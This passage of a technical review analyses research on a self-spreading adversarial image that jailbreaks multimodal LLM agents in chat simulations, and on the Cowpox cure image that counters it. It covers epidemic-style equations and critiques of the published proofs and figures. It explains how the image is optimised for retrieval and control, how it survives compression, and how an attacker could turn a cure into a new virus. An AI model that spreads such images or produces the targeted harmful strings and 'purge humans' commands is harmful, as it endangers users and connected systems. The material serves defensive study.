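The current ratio reached 90% at round 16 with the plain prompts and one to three rounds later with the talkative ones. Gu and colleagues also conclude that larger changes to the image make the attack more efficient. The results for the two border widths support this, but doubling the pixel limit from 8 steps to 16 barely changed the ratios.

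The table has only one row for the plain prompts because the other three kinds of image gave exactly the same cumulative ratios. In all four cases, the cumulative ratio passed 85%, 90% and 95% at average rounds of exactly 14, 15 and 17. Averages over five strings are very unlikely to be whole numbers and match like this unless all the runs had the same seed agent and the same random pairings, and the image almost never failed. If so, the averages cover variation between strings but not variation due to the random pairings.

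That luck matters when the attack starts from one agent, because one time in four that agent answers in both of the first two rounds and infects nobody. Early luck shifts the curve by roughly one or two rounds in either direction. The published runs seem to have been slightly lucky. With a perfect image, the round-by-round rule for the spread predicts averages of 9% carriers at round 8 and 83% at round 16, and the observed current ratios of 14% and 91% are about one round ahead of that. The figure of 94% by round 16 is therefore less certain than its decimals suggest, though this doesn't cast doubt on the outcome.

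Gu and colleagues released code that includes clean chat records and a command for the 256-agent simulation, so others can repeat these runs. Wu and colleagues reran the attack on 128 agents for comparison with their cure and also saw nearly all the agents misbehave.

### Attacks without an infectious image

Gu and colleagues compared the virus image with three simpler attacks. One was a picture of written instructions telling the agent to select the picture, stop describing it and say the harmful string. Written commands inside pictures had worked on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, but they produced no misbehaviour here.

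It isn't clear which step failed. The agents may rarely have retrieved the picture, so LLaVA-1.5 hardly ever saw the instructions, or LLaVA-1.5 may have seen them and described the picture instead of following them. Telling these apart would require showing the picture directly to the model, as in an ordinary jailbreak test.

Another attack used only text. The attacker planted a fake chat record in one agent's history, meant to persuade agents to produce the harmful string and spread it. No agent misbehaved in this attack either. The record had little time to spread, because it disappeared after three rounds unless an agent repeated it, whereas a virus image stays in a ten-image album for about twenty rounds. The result therefore applies to this text and this memory set-up, not to infectious text in general. Ma and colleagues cite a later attack, *Troublemaker*, in which malicious prompts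 did spread between agents.

The remaining attack jailbreaks one new agent in every round. Gu and colleagues assume it works perfectly, so after 32 rounds it has reached 32 of the 256 agents, or one eighth. The virus image reaches all 256 in the same period.

Gu and colleagues did not report a simulation with an image fitted only to control what the models write, without the objective that gets it retrieved. They varied the weight of the retrieval objective, but the lowest value they tried was 0.5, half the default. An image fitted without that objective would still spread a little, because any picture in an album gets sent now and then. When all albums are full, each chat adds one copy of some picture and pushes one picture out, so the average copy produces exactly one new copy before it is removed. If agents retrieved the image no more often than other pictures, its number of copies would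 drift at random, with no tendency to grow. This suggests that the retrieval objective accounts for the exponential growth, as the design intends, but the conclusion is inferred from the storage rule and has not been measured.

### The million-agent run

For larger populations, Gu and colleagues kept the starting share of carriers at one agent in 1,024. They placed the same image in the albums of 16 of 16,384 agents, 128 of 131,072, and 1,024 of 1,048,576. At round 22, the current infection ratios were 95.03%, 96.02% and 96.23%, respectively. Almost all the agents in the largest population had misbehaved before round 32.

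These populations differ in size by a factor of 64, but their curves are nearly the same, as the equation for the spread predicts. Starting from a ratio of 1/1,024, with an image that never fails and is never lost, the round-by-round rule gives 96.25% at round 22. The million-agent run came within 0.02 percentage points of that. The other two fell slightly short, by about as much as chance would produce. Chance in the early rounds typically moves the ratio at round 22 by about one percentage point with 16 seed agents and about a tenth of a point with 1,024.

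The run is a weak test of whether population size affects the spread, but it is better evidence that the image works on nearly every agent. Each of the million agents had its own combination of profile, album and history, and if the image had failed to control one agent in twenty, the current ratio would have been about five percentage points lower. This evidence covers only one target string, because testing more would have taken too much computation. It also apparently covers only the plainer prompts, because Gu and colleagues describe these runs before they introduce the prompts that make agents more talkative.

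The seeding also saved computing time. Gu and colleagues report that 32 rounds with a million agents took nearly a month on eight A100 GPUs (data-centre processors). Those rounds included about 17 million chats, and the model had to generate a plan, a question and an answer for each one.

With a single seed agent, the same run would have reached a current ratio of 96% at about round 39 instead of round 22, according to the round-by-round rule. The less accurate continuous formula gives a delay of about 14 rounds rather than 17. At the same computing speed, the extra rounds would have taken about two more weeks.

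Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about the number of seed agents. They state it in the main text and the appendix, but in the caption of the paper's first figure they describe an attacker who puts the image into the memory of one randomly selected agent out of a million, after which the infection ratio approaches 100% within 27 to 31 rounds. Their post about the work on their laboratory's website repeats this account without mentioning the 1,024 copies. Their conference slides correctly label the large runs with a fixed starting share of 1/1,024. With one seed agent, the infection would take roughly 44 to 48 rounds to spread that far, rather than 27 to 31.

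The largest population reported infected from a single agent has 1,024 members. It is still reasonable to believe that one agent would be enough to infect a million. The first rounds of an outbreak look the same in small and large populations, because nearly every agent that a carrier meets is clean, and the image got through those rounds in the smaller runs. The extra rounds needed to reach a million agents remain untested. The image was fitted to chats from 32 rounds of clean conversation, and an outbreak from a single agent would last well beyond that, so the later chats might differ from those used for fitting. They probably wouldn't differ by much, because the chat histories hold only three entries.

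### Shorter albums and longer histories

Images drop out of a shorter album sooner, so Gu and colleagues varied the album length to see how much forgetting limits the attack. They used the talkative prompts and four images, two with altered borders and two with altered pixels. The ranges below cover all four.

| Album length | Current ratio at round 16 | Average round at which the current ratio first reached 90% |
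|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44–56% | 23.0–23.8 |
| 4 | 72–80% | 18.2–19.0 |
| 6 | 86–90% | 16.2–18.0 |
| 8 | 86–90% | 16.4–18.0 |
| 10 | 78–90% | 16.6–18.4 |

Even albums of two pictures only delayed the attack.

These runs also distinguish between the two predictions for the plateau with two-image albums, which are at most 50% carriers if γ is constant and nearly all agents under the album rule. The current ratio had passed 90% by round 23, which fits only the album rule. At round 16 it was still between 44% and 56%, so stopping the simulation there could have wrongly suggested that the attack had levelled off at half the population.

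Longer albums test the point less well. With ten pictures, a copy survives for about twenty rounds, so a 32-round simulation ends before forgetting has had much effect. A copy in a two-image album lasts about four rounds, so most of the early copies were gone well before round 23. By the album calculation, the current ratio can stay above 90% with two-image albums only if carriers retrieve the image at least 91% of the time.

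The attack was fastest with albums of about six pictures and slightly slower with ten. Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition, since a longer album contains more ordinary pictures that might outscore the virus image. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The drop is large for only one of the four images (from 88% to 78% at round 16, for the 6-pixel border) and close to zero for the other three. Even with the same default set-up (ten pictures, three history entries and the talkative prompts), the current ratio at round 16 differs by 2 to 7 points between these tests and the main results, depending on the image.

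The same caution applies to the length of the chat history. Gu and colleagues fitted the image to agents that remember three exchanges and tested it on agents that remember up to fifteen. A longer history gives the model more text that the attacker has not seen, which could weaken the image's control. With longer histories, the current ratio at round 16 rose from 78% to 87% for one border image and fell for the two pixel images, in one case from 85% to 78%. The average round at which the ratio first reached 90% moved by less than two rounds in every case. Gu and colleagues conclude that history length makes no significant difference, and these figures are consistent with that.

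### Fewer records and damaged images

To fit the image, the attacker needs records of how such agents talk. Gu and colleagues tested how many by repeating the fitting with between 1 and 512 records. For both kinds of image, the infection ratio at round 16 generally rose with the number of records. Gu and colleagues point out that a limited number could already produce substantial infection, which weakens the objection that real chat records would be hard to get. But an attacker with few records would also have few for checking the image, and checking matters because longer fitting sometimes makes an image worse.

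The method of calculating the pixel changes matters at least as much. Gu and colleagues used a method with momentum, in which each step continues partly in the direction of the previous steps. The best image made this way led 88% of the agents to misbehave by round 16, compared with 59% for the best image made without momentum. Another method that also used momentum reached 89%. They left further improvements for later work, so stronger attacks than the ones simulated may be possible.

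Images also get altered by accident. A program may shrink or compress a picture before storing it, which can spoil an adversarial image because it depends on exact pixel values. Gu and colleagues simulated this by randomly resizing images to between 224 and 448 pixels on a side and applying mirror-image flips and JPEG compression, each half of the time. The current ratio still climbed to about 90% but then fluctuated noticeably, whereas it had stayed close to 100% in the runs with unaltered images.

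The attacker had two advantages in this test, which make the result less alarming. First, they knew about the damage in advance and applied the same random changes while fitting the image, so that it would survive them. Second, they could alter the image more than in the main tests, with either a border 16 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of the picture, or changes of up to 32 steps in every pixel. Gu and colleagues say they chose these larger limits to reach a high infection rate under difficult conditions. The test therefore shows that routine damage is no defence against an attacker who prepares for it and doesn't need the changes to be subtle. The runs did not test how an ordinary virus image would fare in a system that compresses its pictures unexpectedly.

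### When the image has too little room

Tighter limits on the image caused failures only with the talkative prompts. Gu and colleagues found several failures with borders narrower than 6 pixels or pixel changes of fewer than 8 steps, but they don't give the number of attempts, so the failure rate at these limits is unknown. They studied three failures with 4-pixel borders in detail. In all three, β stayed high while α fell, so the image kept spreading but no longer reliably produced the exact replies intended.

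The replies often differed very little from the target. In one of the three runs, an agent replaced an insult in the target with a different insult. In another, an agent repeated the whole target and then asked for the colour of the sky in the image. In the third, an agent added that it was speaking as its character, probably because the prompts tell the model to behave as that character.

Gu and colleagues used BLEU to measure overlap in wording and Perspective, an online service, to rate the replies' toxicity from 0 to 1. The average toxicity scores for the three runs were 0.95, 0.63 and 0.58, broadly in line with the BLEU scores. Because BLEU is free, they used it to redraw the infection curves, counting near matches as harmful.

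Counting near matches seems right for hateful or threatening sentences, which stay harmful when a word changes. But BLEU measures resemblance to the target rather than harm, so a reply that quoted the target to refuse it could also score well. The redrawn curves are better read as showing how many agents the image still influenced.

### Function calls and other models

In one experiment, exact matching was the appropriate test because the target was a command. Many agents act by writing short structured text that another program reads and carries out, and a wrong character can make the command unreadable. Gu and colleagues chose a call to an invented function named "purge", with "humans" as its object. Almost all the agents produced it word for word before round 24.

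The function only printed a message. Gu and colleagues call it a placeholder for a real function in an actual application. In their slides, they also describe possible harms such as stealing data from phones or attacking friendly forces in a war, but they did not test these. The run shows that the image can make agents write precise commands. Whether a command does damage depends on which functions the agents may call and whether anything checks the call first. The simulation included neither real functions nor checks.

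The attack also worked when Gu and colleagues repeated it on populations running the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, another openly available model that reads text and images. When they entered the harmful strings directly, without an attack, the larger LLaVA resisted 96.7% of them and the smaller one 95.1%, so the larger model was not a much harder target to begin with.

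Gu and colleagues then mixed the models, giving half of the 256 agents LLaVA-1.5 and the other half InstructBLIP. By the end, almost all the agents of both kinds had misbehaved. They had fitted the image to both models at once, which required the internal parameters of each. The experiment therefore shows that one image can control two models, but not whether it would work on a model it wasn't fitted to.

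If someone ran that test, the infection ratio alone could be misleading. Even if InstructBLIP ignored an image fitted only to LLaVA, its agents would still pass the image on, as long as they used the same retrieval encoder and wrote similar plans. Mixing models can reduce the number of agents that misbehave, but it would slow the spread only if the agents also retrieved pictures differently.

### What stayed the same in every run

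All these experiments use variations of one design, in which randomly paired agents only chat about pictures. Gu and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Wu and colleagues, who adopted the design, acknowledge that both the attack and their cure would need changes in systems whose agents work differently, and that the results might differ.

The simulation unrealistically includes a picture in every chat, but by the album calculation the attack would still spread if agents exchanged pictures only occasionally. If they sent pictures in only one chat out of five, the virus image would spread a fifth as often, but new pictures would also push it out of the albums a fifth as often. Each carrier would still infect the same number of others before losing its copy, so the outbreak would reach the same final level but take about five times as many rounds.

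The source of the pictures matters much more. After the start, the only new pictures a simulated agent receives come from other agents. The robots that Gu and colleagues have in mind would also store what their own cameras record, and each of those pictures would push out an older one. Suppose an album holds ten pictures and nine out of every ten new ones come from the agent's camera. A copy of the virus image would last only long enough for its carrier to answer about one question and ask roughly one. Even if the carrier retrieved the image every time, it would infect only about one other agent, so the image would not tend to multiply. With albums of a hundred pictures, each carrier would infect about ten others, and the attack would work again.

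Gu and colleagues did not include pictures from outside the population in any of their simulations, so they did not test this prediction. Estimating the risk to a real system would require knowing how many of the pictures in an agent's memory came from other agents, how long they stay there, and how reliably the agent retrieves the virus image.

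## The condition under which a cure restores the population

In the simulated attacks, an agent lost the virus image only when newer pictures happened to push it out of its album. Wu and colleagues designed Cowpox to displace it with a harmless cure image. Retrieval selects the cure over the virus image, so agents that hold both pass on the cure. The defender has to control only a few agents, since the others run unchanged and spread the cure for the same reason they spread the virus image. This suits large populations running on phones and vehicles, where a defender may be unable to modify most agents.

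### How a defended agent makes the cure

After a defended agent answers a question, it passes the answer to an inspector, a language model that judges whether the text is harmful. The agent picks the inspector's instructions at random from a pool of templates, which makes it harder for an attacker to find wording that evades detection. If the inspector flags the answer, the agent treats the image it has just received as a virus image, computes a cure, and stores the cure in its album in place of that image. When the agent next asks a question, its retrieval module will probably choose the cure and send it on.

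The inspector reads only the text, so it would miss a virus image that spread without making agents write anything harmful. If the image does produce harmful text, an occasional miss only delays the cure, because a defended agent usually encounters the image several times.

There are two ways to build the cure. Both use a plan P′ of the kind an agent writes when its chat history contains harmful text. The first way starts from the virus image V and looks for pixel changes φ that maximise

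score(P′, V + φ) + L(V + φ),

where L measures how far the model's response is from the harmful text. The first term makes retrieval favour the new image, and the second breaks the image's control over the model. Wu and colleagues found that they could usually drop the second term. With enough steps, raising the retrieval score alone made the image lose its harmful effect. They suggest that this resembles the way a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. It may be enough to say that the harmful effect depends on a precise pattern of pixels, and the new calculation does nothing to preserve it. But it does nothing to guarantee its removal either, and their algorithm does not test the finished cure on the model before releasing it.

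This method suits agents that collect their own pictures, because the virus image may be an altered version of a useful photograph. If the virus image shows nothing meaningful, the agent can start from a harmless picture H instead. This requires it to keep a store of harmless pictures from earlier chats. The model writes a caption C for the picture, and the agent then looks for changes that increase

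score(P′, H + φ) + score(C, H + φ).

The caption term keeps the picture easy to retrieve when an agent is looking for what the picture shows. The calculation stops once the picture scores at least as high as the virus image against P′.

Wu and colleagues print the chat logs of one agent, Mary, who caught the virus image early in the run and was still writing the harmful string in round 24. In round 25, an agent called Leanna sent her the cure, and in round 26 Mary sent it to another agent, Trevor. Mary's album still contained three copies of the virus image at that point, because the cure had outranked them without deleting them.

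### Three groups of agents

The population now has three groups: clean agents, virus carriers and cure carriers. Let their shares be s, c and k, which add up to 1. An agent that holds both images, like Mary, belongs to the group whose image it currently tends to retrieve. Four kinds of chat can move an answerer from one group to another:

| Asker | Answerer before the chat | Answerer after the chat | Probability |
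|---|---|---|---|
| Virus carrier | Clean | Virus carrier | β |
| Cure carrier | Clean | Cure carrier | δ |
| Cure carrier | Virus carrier | Cure carrier | ε |
| Virus carrier | Cure carrier | Virus carrier | η |

Biologists use similar models for competing strains of a parasite. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, calls this approach a superinfection framework, in which each host has one strain at a time but another can displace it.

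Suppose 1,000 agents include 500 virus carriers, 100 cure carriers and 400 clean agents, and that β = 0.8, δ = 0.4, ε = 0.8 and η = 0.2. On average, a virus carrier questions a clean agent in 100 of the 500 pairs, which creates 80 new virus carriers. A cure carrier questions a clean agent in 20 pairs, which creates 8 new cure carriers. In 25 pairs, a cure carrier questions a virus carrier, and 20 of those virus carriers become cure carriers. In another 25, a virus carrier questions a cure carrier, and 5 of those cure carriers become virus carriers. The next round begins with an average of 565 virus carriers, 123 cure carriers and 312 clean agents.

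Both images have spread, and the virus image has gained more agents than the cure, even though ε is four times η. A cure that eventually clears the population can therefore still allow a large outbreak first.

Written as differential equations, the same bookkeeping gives

dc/dt = ½c[βs − (ε − η)k]

dk/dt = ½k[δs + (ε − η)c].

The terms for conversion between virus carriers and cure carriers appear in both equations with opposite signs, because each agent that converts leaves one group and joins the other. The equations apply after a defended agent has made the first cure. Until then, the virus image spreads as it would without a defence.

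### Why the cure takes over when ε > η

Wu and colleagues prove their result for the case δ = ε, in which the cure converts clean agents as easily as virus carriers. The argument also works for any δ above zero:

1. If ε > η, both terms in the brackets of the second equation are positive or zero, so the share of cure carriers never falls.
2. Let m be the smaller of δ and ε − η. The expression in the brackets is then at least m(s + c).
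3. Every agent without the cure is either clean or a virus carrier, so s + c = 1 − k. Hence dk/dt ≥ ½mk(1 − k).
4. The right-hand side is positive whenever k is between 0 and 1. The cure's share therefore keeps growing and cannot level off below 1.
5. As k approaches 1, c must approach 0.

β does not appear in these steps. However easily the virus image infects clean agents, it gains only a temporary lead, because clean agents run out and the cure then converts virus carriers faster than they convert back.

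Step 3 also limits how long the takeover can last. If δ is at least ε − η, a cure with ε = 0.9 and η = 0.1 needs at most about 23 rounds to grow from 1% of the agents to 99%. A cure with ε = 0.6 and η = 0.5 may need about 184 rounds. Both cures satisfy the condition, but the second could leave many agents misbehaving for a long time.

Wu and colleagues first state the condition as ε ≥ η and then use ε > η. Only the strict inequality is correct. When ε = η, the first equation becomes dc/dt = ½βcs, which is never negative, so the share of virus carriers cannot fall. The remaining clean agents each end up with one of the two images. If 30% of agents carry the virus image and 20% the cure, and β = δ, the population ends up with 60% virus carriers and 40% cure carriers.

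Some cure carriers must also exist at the start, because if k = 0, then dk/dt = 0 and no cure ever appears. In a real population, one copy might not be enough, because the virus image could displace it before it spreads. When almost every other agent is a virus carrier, the cures descended from a single carrier all die out with probability η/ε, which is 11% for the stronger cure above and 83% for the weaker one. Defended agents reduce this risk considerably, since they can make another cure whenever they detect the virus image again. The equations leave out these additional cures.

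### What the proof assumes

Like the basic model, the equations assume a very large population and random mixing. A group of agents that talked only among themselves would never receive the cure unless at least one of them was defended.

The proof also assumes that agents never forget. Wu and colleagues let γ approach zero, so that neither image ever drops out of an album, and let the chat history become infinitely long. They say that δ then approaches ε. Their simulated agents have short memories, so the proof describes a different population from the one they test. Setting δ equal to ε does not affect the outcome, since any positive δ gives the same one, but ignoring forgetting does.

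Finally, the proof concerns ε and η, but a defended agent can only adjust retrieval scores. Wu and colleagues connect the two by claiming that ε > η exactly when the cure has a higher expected score than the virus image. This isn't true in general. As with the virus image, a few very good matches can raise the cure's average, so a cure with the higher average may still score lower than the virus image on most plans. The published algorithm stops once the cure matches the virus image's score on the plan used to build it, so its success with other agents' plans depends on how similar they are to that plan.

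### Replacement and forgetting

The recovery condition that Gu and colleagues derived, β ≤ 2γ, relies on agents forgetting the adversarial image, so it cannot hold for any infectious image if γ = 0. The condition ε > η relies on the cure replacing that image, which works even if agents forget nothing, but they end up carrying the cure instead of being clean.

This makes replacement much easier to achieve with long albums. Forgetting alone clears the infection from ten-picture albums only if β falls to 0.1, but a cure can work with β still close to 1, provided it prevails in albums that contain both images.

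The two mechanisms overlap while the cure spreads. In each round, a virus carrier has a ½εk chance of being an answerer, meeting a cure carrier and converting. If half of the agents carry the cure and ε = 0.8, this chance is 20%, four times the 5% that corresponds to ordinary forgetting in a ten-picture album. For the virus image, the cure therefore acts like an increase in γ that grows as the cure spreads, although conversions back to the virus image partly cancel this effect.

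### Putting forgetting back into the model

Forgetting removes the cure as well as the virus image, and this can reverse the result. The following calculation extends the model of Wu and colleagues by letting every carrier of either image lose it with probability g per round and become clean:

dc/dt = ½c[βs − (ε − η)k] − gc

dk/dt = ½k[δs + (ε − η)c] − gk.

Suppose the cure has already removed nearly all the virus carriers. The cure now behaves like a single infection in the basic model. If δ is greater than 2g, its share settles at 1 − 2g/δ, and the remaining 2g/δ of the agents are clean. A few new copies of the virus image can then infect these clean agents, but they lose ground among the cure carriers. Putting the two shares into the first equation shows that the virus carriers increase if

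g(β/δ − 1) > ½(ε − η)(1 − 2g/δ).

The left side is positive only if β > δ, meaning that the virus image infects clean agents more easily than the cure converts them. Forgetting keeps producing clean agents, so the virus image always has more to infect. If δ ≥ β, forgetting cannot bring the virus image back as long as ε > η.

With β = 0.9, δ = 0.3 and g = 0.05 (the average rate for ten-picture albums), the left side is 0.1. If ε = 0.6 and η = 0.5, the right side is about 0.03, so the virus image returns. The population settles at 57% virus carriers, 29% cure carriers and 14% clean agents. Without the cure, 89% would be virus carriers, so the cure helps but doesn't restore the population. If ε = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the right side is about 0.27, so the virus image dies out, and two thirds of the agents keep the cure.

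Even a cure that never loses to the virus image can fail this test. If η = 0 and δ = ε, the condition for the virus image to return simplifies to

β/(2g) > (δ/(2g))².

Here β/(2g) and δ/(2g) are the basic reproduction numbers of the virus image and the cure image, so the virus image survives if its number exceeds the square of the cure's. With g = 0.05, β = 0.9 and δ = ε = 0.25, the numbers are 9 and 2.5. The virus image survives because 9 is greater than 2.5² = 6.25, and about 12% of the agents remain virus carriers.

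*Global stability of a multistrain SIS model with superinfection and patch structure* (Dénes, Muroya and Röst, 2018) contains a theorem that supports this part of the calculation. In its model, hosts recover, and a stronger strain takes over hosts of a weaker one as easily as it infects uninfected hosts, but a weaker strain can't take over hosts of a stronger one. With two strains in one location, this is the model above with η = 0 and δ = ε. The theorem shows that the population always approaches the same stable state if every strain is present at the start, and that the weaker strain can survive in that state.

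As with the virus image, however, a constant rate overstates forgetting in real albums once the cure is common. With δ = 0.3 and ten pictures, only about 3% of the agents would be clean under the album rule, compared with 33% at a constant rate. With so few clean agents, the virus image could not return even when ε = 0.6 and η = 0.5. Shorter albums protect less well, and with five pictures about 32% of the agents would be clean. When Wu and colleagues varied the album length, they likewise concluded that agents with shorter albums tend to forget the cure and become vulnerable again.

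Albums also create a risk that the equations leave out. Suppose a cure carrier receives the virus image but keeps retrieving the cure. The cure is the older image, so it drops out of the album first unless another copy arrives. The agent then becomes a virus carrier even if no virus carrier sends it anything more. In the equations, an agent that forgets the cure always becomes clean.

### Why clean agents may be slow to spread the cure

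The virus image can return only if δ is lower than β, so it matters how readily clean agents take up the cure. Wu and colleagues build the cure to score well against plans written after harmful chats. They say an agent must have harmful text in its history to retrieve the cure.

A cure-carrying asker picks its image before the answerer's history or album has any influence, so it is as likely to send the cure to a clean agent as to a virus carrier. Any difference between δ and ε must come from what the answerer does with the cure later. A virus carrier usually has harmful text in its history, so its next plan is likely to resemble P′ and retrieve the cure. A clean agent's next plan might be about a garden bench, and its retrieval module may then return an image of a bench instead, in which case the agent stores the cure but doesn't pass it on.

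The model counts an agent with an unused cure as clean and gives it the full chance β of infection, which is probably too high. If the agent later receives the virus image, the harmful chat that comes with it enters the agent's history, and the stored cure may then outrank the virus image. Wu and colleagues describe agents holding the cure as temporarily immune.

A short history can also weaken the cure in agents that were already spreading it. The last harmful exchange drops out of the history long before the cure drops out of the album, and ordinary pictures may then outrank the cure. In the model, this means that agents forget the cure faster than the virus image. In the example with ε = 0.9 and η = 0.1, doubling the rate at which agents forget the cure from 0.05 to 0.1, without changing the rate for the virus image, lets the virus image return, but only to about 6% of the agents.

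Assuming an infinitely long history removes this problem, because harmful text then never disappears. In practice, the caption term should help when the agent builds the cure from a harmless picture, since it keeps the score high for ordinary chats about the picture's subject. For example, Mary's history contained two exchanges about the fishbowl by round 26, which could keep her plans close to that picture after the harmful text had gone.

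### The condition with β in place of η

Ma and colleagues cite Cowpox for a different condition. They say the cure eradicates the virus image if it converts virus carriers more readily than the virus image infects clean agents (ε > β). Later in the analysis, they also require ε > η.

The proof supports the condition ε > η, which means that cure carriers convert virus carriers faster than the virus image converts cure carriers. Without forgetting, ε > β is neither sufficient nor necessary for the cure to take over. If β = 0.5, ε = 0.6 and η = 0.7, then ε > β holds, but the virus image takes over the population because η is greater than ε. If β = 0.9, ε = 0.6 and η = 0.1, then ε > β fails, but the cure still takes over.

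Requiring both conditions makes more sense when agents forget, because β then affects the outcome. If δ = ε and agents forget both images at the same rate, the two conditions together guarantee that the virus image disappears, because the cure spreads faster among clean agents and also gains on the virus image when their carriers meet. But this guarantee depends on δ being high. The comparison that matters among clean agents is between β and δ, and neither condition includes δ. With β = 0.5, δ = 0.15, ε = 0.6, η = 0.55 and g = 0.05, for example, both conditions hold and the virus image still returns.

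Ma and colleagues use their version of the condition mainly to argue that a successful cure makes the agents' chats less varied. That objection does not depend on which condition is right, because it concerns what happens after the cure has spread.

### Whether every virus image has a cure

The condition ε > η is useful only if a defended agent can find an image that meets it. Wu and colleagues argue that it always can, because the defender has to maximise only the retrieval score, while the attacker's image must also make the model write the harmful text. The defender can choose from every image available to the attacker and many that the attacker cannot use, so the defender's best score must be at least as high. They state this as a proposition that, for any virus image v, there is a cure c with score(P′, c) ≥ score(P′, v).

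The proposition is true as written but too weak. It doesn't require c to be harmless, so the virus image itself satisfies the inequality by scoring as high as itself. It also allows a tie, but the population recovers only if ε is strictly greater than η. The defender therefore needs a harmless image that scores higher than the virus. One probably exists in most cases, because the image that best combines retrieval with control over the model is rarely the best for retrieval alone, and small changes that raise the retrieval score tend to stop the image from controlling the model. This is a good practical reason to expect a cure, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

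The argument also assumes that both sides can alter images equally freely. If the attacker could change the whole image while the defender could change only a 6-pixel border, some of the attacker's options would be unavailable to the defender. This should rarely be a problem, since the attacker usually wants the changes to go unnoticed and the defender doesn't need to hide them.

Even if every virus image has a cure, an attacker who controls an agent can receive the cure, adjust it until it scores even higher and causes harm again, and release the result as a new virus image. Wu and colleagues test one such response. The defender can then build another cure, but the new virus image spreads freely until a defended agent receives it, detects it and finishes calculating the cure. The proposition does not cover how much harm occurs during each delay.

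The defender would have the greatest advantage if the cure already had the highest possible retrieval score, because no virus image could then beat it on the same plans. The published algorithm for harmless pictures stops as soon as the cure scores as well as the current virus image, which leaves the attacker room to improve. Continuing the calculation would make the next attack harder but delay the first cure. It still wouldn't stop attacks permanently, because an attacker could choose a different harmful text, which would change the agents' histories and therefore the plans on which the two images compete.

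## Simulations of the cure

The proof that a cure can take over does not establish how many agents misbehave before it does. Wu and colleagues measured this in populations of 128 agents running LLaVA-1.5, with talkative prompts and the default memory lengths. They defended four agents, about 3% of the population, and ran each simulation for 64 rounds. The attack apparently started from one seed agent.

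### Recovery after most agents have misbehaved

The table compares populations with and without the cure. The cures in these runs came from altering the virus image itself.

| Change to the virus image | Highest current ratio, with the cure | Current ratio at round 50, with and without the cure | Cumulative ratio at round 32, with and without the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 74% | 3%, 94% | 91%, 100% |
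| Border, 8 pixels wide | 76% | 2%, 99% | 91%, 100% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8 steps | 55% | 3%, 97% | 84%, 94% |
| Every pixel, by up to 16 steps | 69% | 2%, 94% | 90%, 100% |

With the 6-pixel border, 55% of the agents were still misbehaving at round 32. That share fell to 10% by round 38 and to 3%, or four agents, by round 50. The population recovers, but only after about nine in ten agents have produced the harmful string at least once. If another program ran the string as a command, the recovery would come too late to prevent most of the damage.

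The cure did spare a few agents. The cumulative ratio stayed below 95% through all 64 rounds in every run with the cure, so at least seven of the 128 agents never misbehaved. Wu and colleagues credit an "immune barrier", meaning that agents with the cure in their albums do not get infected. That claim is too strong, because a cure carrier still sees the virus image when a virus carrier questions it, and can write the harmful answer. Most of the protection must therefore be indirect, as fewer and fewer askers send the virus image.

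They also tested cures made from a harmless picture and concluded that starting from the virus image usually works better, because that image already scores highly in retrieval. The difference is small. Cures made from the virus image brought the current ratio down to 10% one or two rounds sooner in all four comparisons, but the peak was lower in only two.

The published figures should be read with some caution. Each row probably comes from a single run, because nearly every ratio equals a whole number of agents out of 128, and averages over several runs would rarely do that. Three of the twelve rows also contain an impossible pair of values at round 16, with more agents misbehaving in that round than had misbehaved in total by then. The results without the cure are almost identical for the 6-pixel border and the 16-step pixel change, so one row may be a copy of the other. The contrast between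 populations with and without the cure is still clear. By round 50, the other two populations without it were at 97% and 99%, while all eight with it were at about 3% or less.

### Why a weak inspector is enough

The inspector was the same LLaVA model, prompted to reply yes or no to whether an answer was harmful. Wu and colleagues tested it on a mixture of harmful strings from AdvBench and ordinary answers from the agents' chats, and it classified 84.7% of them correctly in one pass. Checking each answer three times and flagging it if any reply was yes raised the accuracy to 89.1%.

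They label the errors as false positive and false negative rates, but in both versions the two error figures and the accuracy add up to 100%, so the errors must be shares of all the answers tested. With one pass, 12.5% of all answers were harmful ones that the inspector missed, and 2.8% were harmless ones that it flagged. With three passes, the figures were 3.0% and 7.9%. If half of the test answers were harmful (the paper doesn't give the actual share), the inspector missed a quarter of the harmful ones with one pass.

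Even an inspector that misses a quarter of the virus images defended agents receive would hardly delay the cure. Suppose half of the population carries the virus image and always retrieves it. A defended agent answers in half of the rounds, and half of its partners are carriers, so it receives the image about once every four rounds. Four defended agents together receive it about once per round, so the inspector still catches it about three times every four rounds.

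But this reasoning holds only if the inspector's misses are roughly independent. They may not be, because all the agents in an attack write the same string, and an inspector that judges it harmless once may do so every time. The randomly chosen instructions vary the wording of the inspector's question, but not the answer it has to judge. An average over many strings can't show how often an inspector keeps missing the same one.

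A single false alarm can release a cure image that many agents then retrieve, even when no virus image is present. Wu and colleagues overlook this when they say that false alarms matter less because so few agents are defended. There is some evidence that unnecessary cures do little harm. In a run of 128 rounds without an attack, four defended agents would give about 256 answers, at least seven of which would trigger an unnecessary cure at the measured rate. In such a run, the agents answered test questions almost as well as they did without the defence.

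### How many agents to defend

With more defended agents, the population recovered sooner and the peak was lower. Wu and colleagues tested up to 16 defended agents, and the highest current ratio fell from about 100% to nearly 40% as the number increased. The plot also includes a population with no defended agents, so the 100% figure may come from that run.

The number of defended agents matters because the cure cannot start until the virus image reaches one of them. A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how large the effect is. If every clean agent is equally likely to be the next one infected, four defended agents divide the order of infection into five stretches of equal average length. On average, about a fifth of the population therefore catches the virus image before the first defended agent does. With one defended agent, the average share is a half, and with 16 it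 is a seventeenth, or about 6%.

The population size doesn't enter this calculation, but the cure takes longer to catch up in a larger population because it starts from one copy against more virus carriers. With four defended agents, there are about 25 carriers when the first cure appears in a population of 128, and about 100 in a population of 512. This matches the simulations by Wu and colleagues. When they increased the population from 128 to 512 and still defended four agents, the peak came later and was higher, and a smaller share of the agents escaped. Getting the same protection in a larger population therefore requires defending more agents.

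They also varied the number of seed agents from 1 to 16. More seeds moved the whole curve earlier but left its peak almost unchanged. The head start again explains most of this. About 25 agents would catch the image anyway before a defended one does, so a few extra seeds add little. They expect the peak would eventually rise if the attacker started with still more seeds.

### Memory length, ten viruses and mixed populations

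Wu and colleagues tried albums of 5 to 15 pictures. Their wording is ambiguous, but their explanation only makes sense if shorter albums lowered the peak of the current ratio and raised the final cumulative ratio. Agents with short albums lose the virus image sooner, so fewer of them misbehave at once. But they also lose the cure sooner, which gives the virus image more time to reach new agents.

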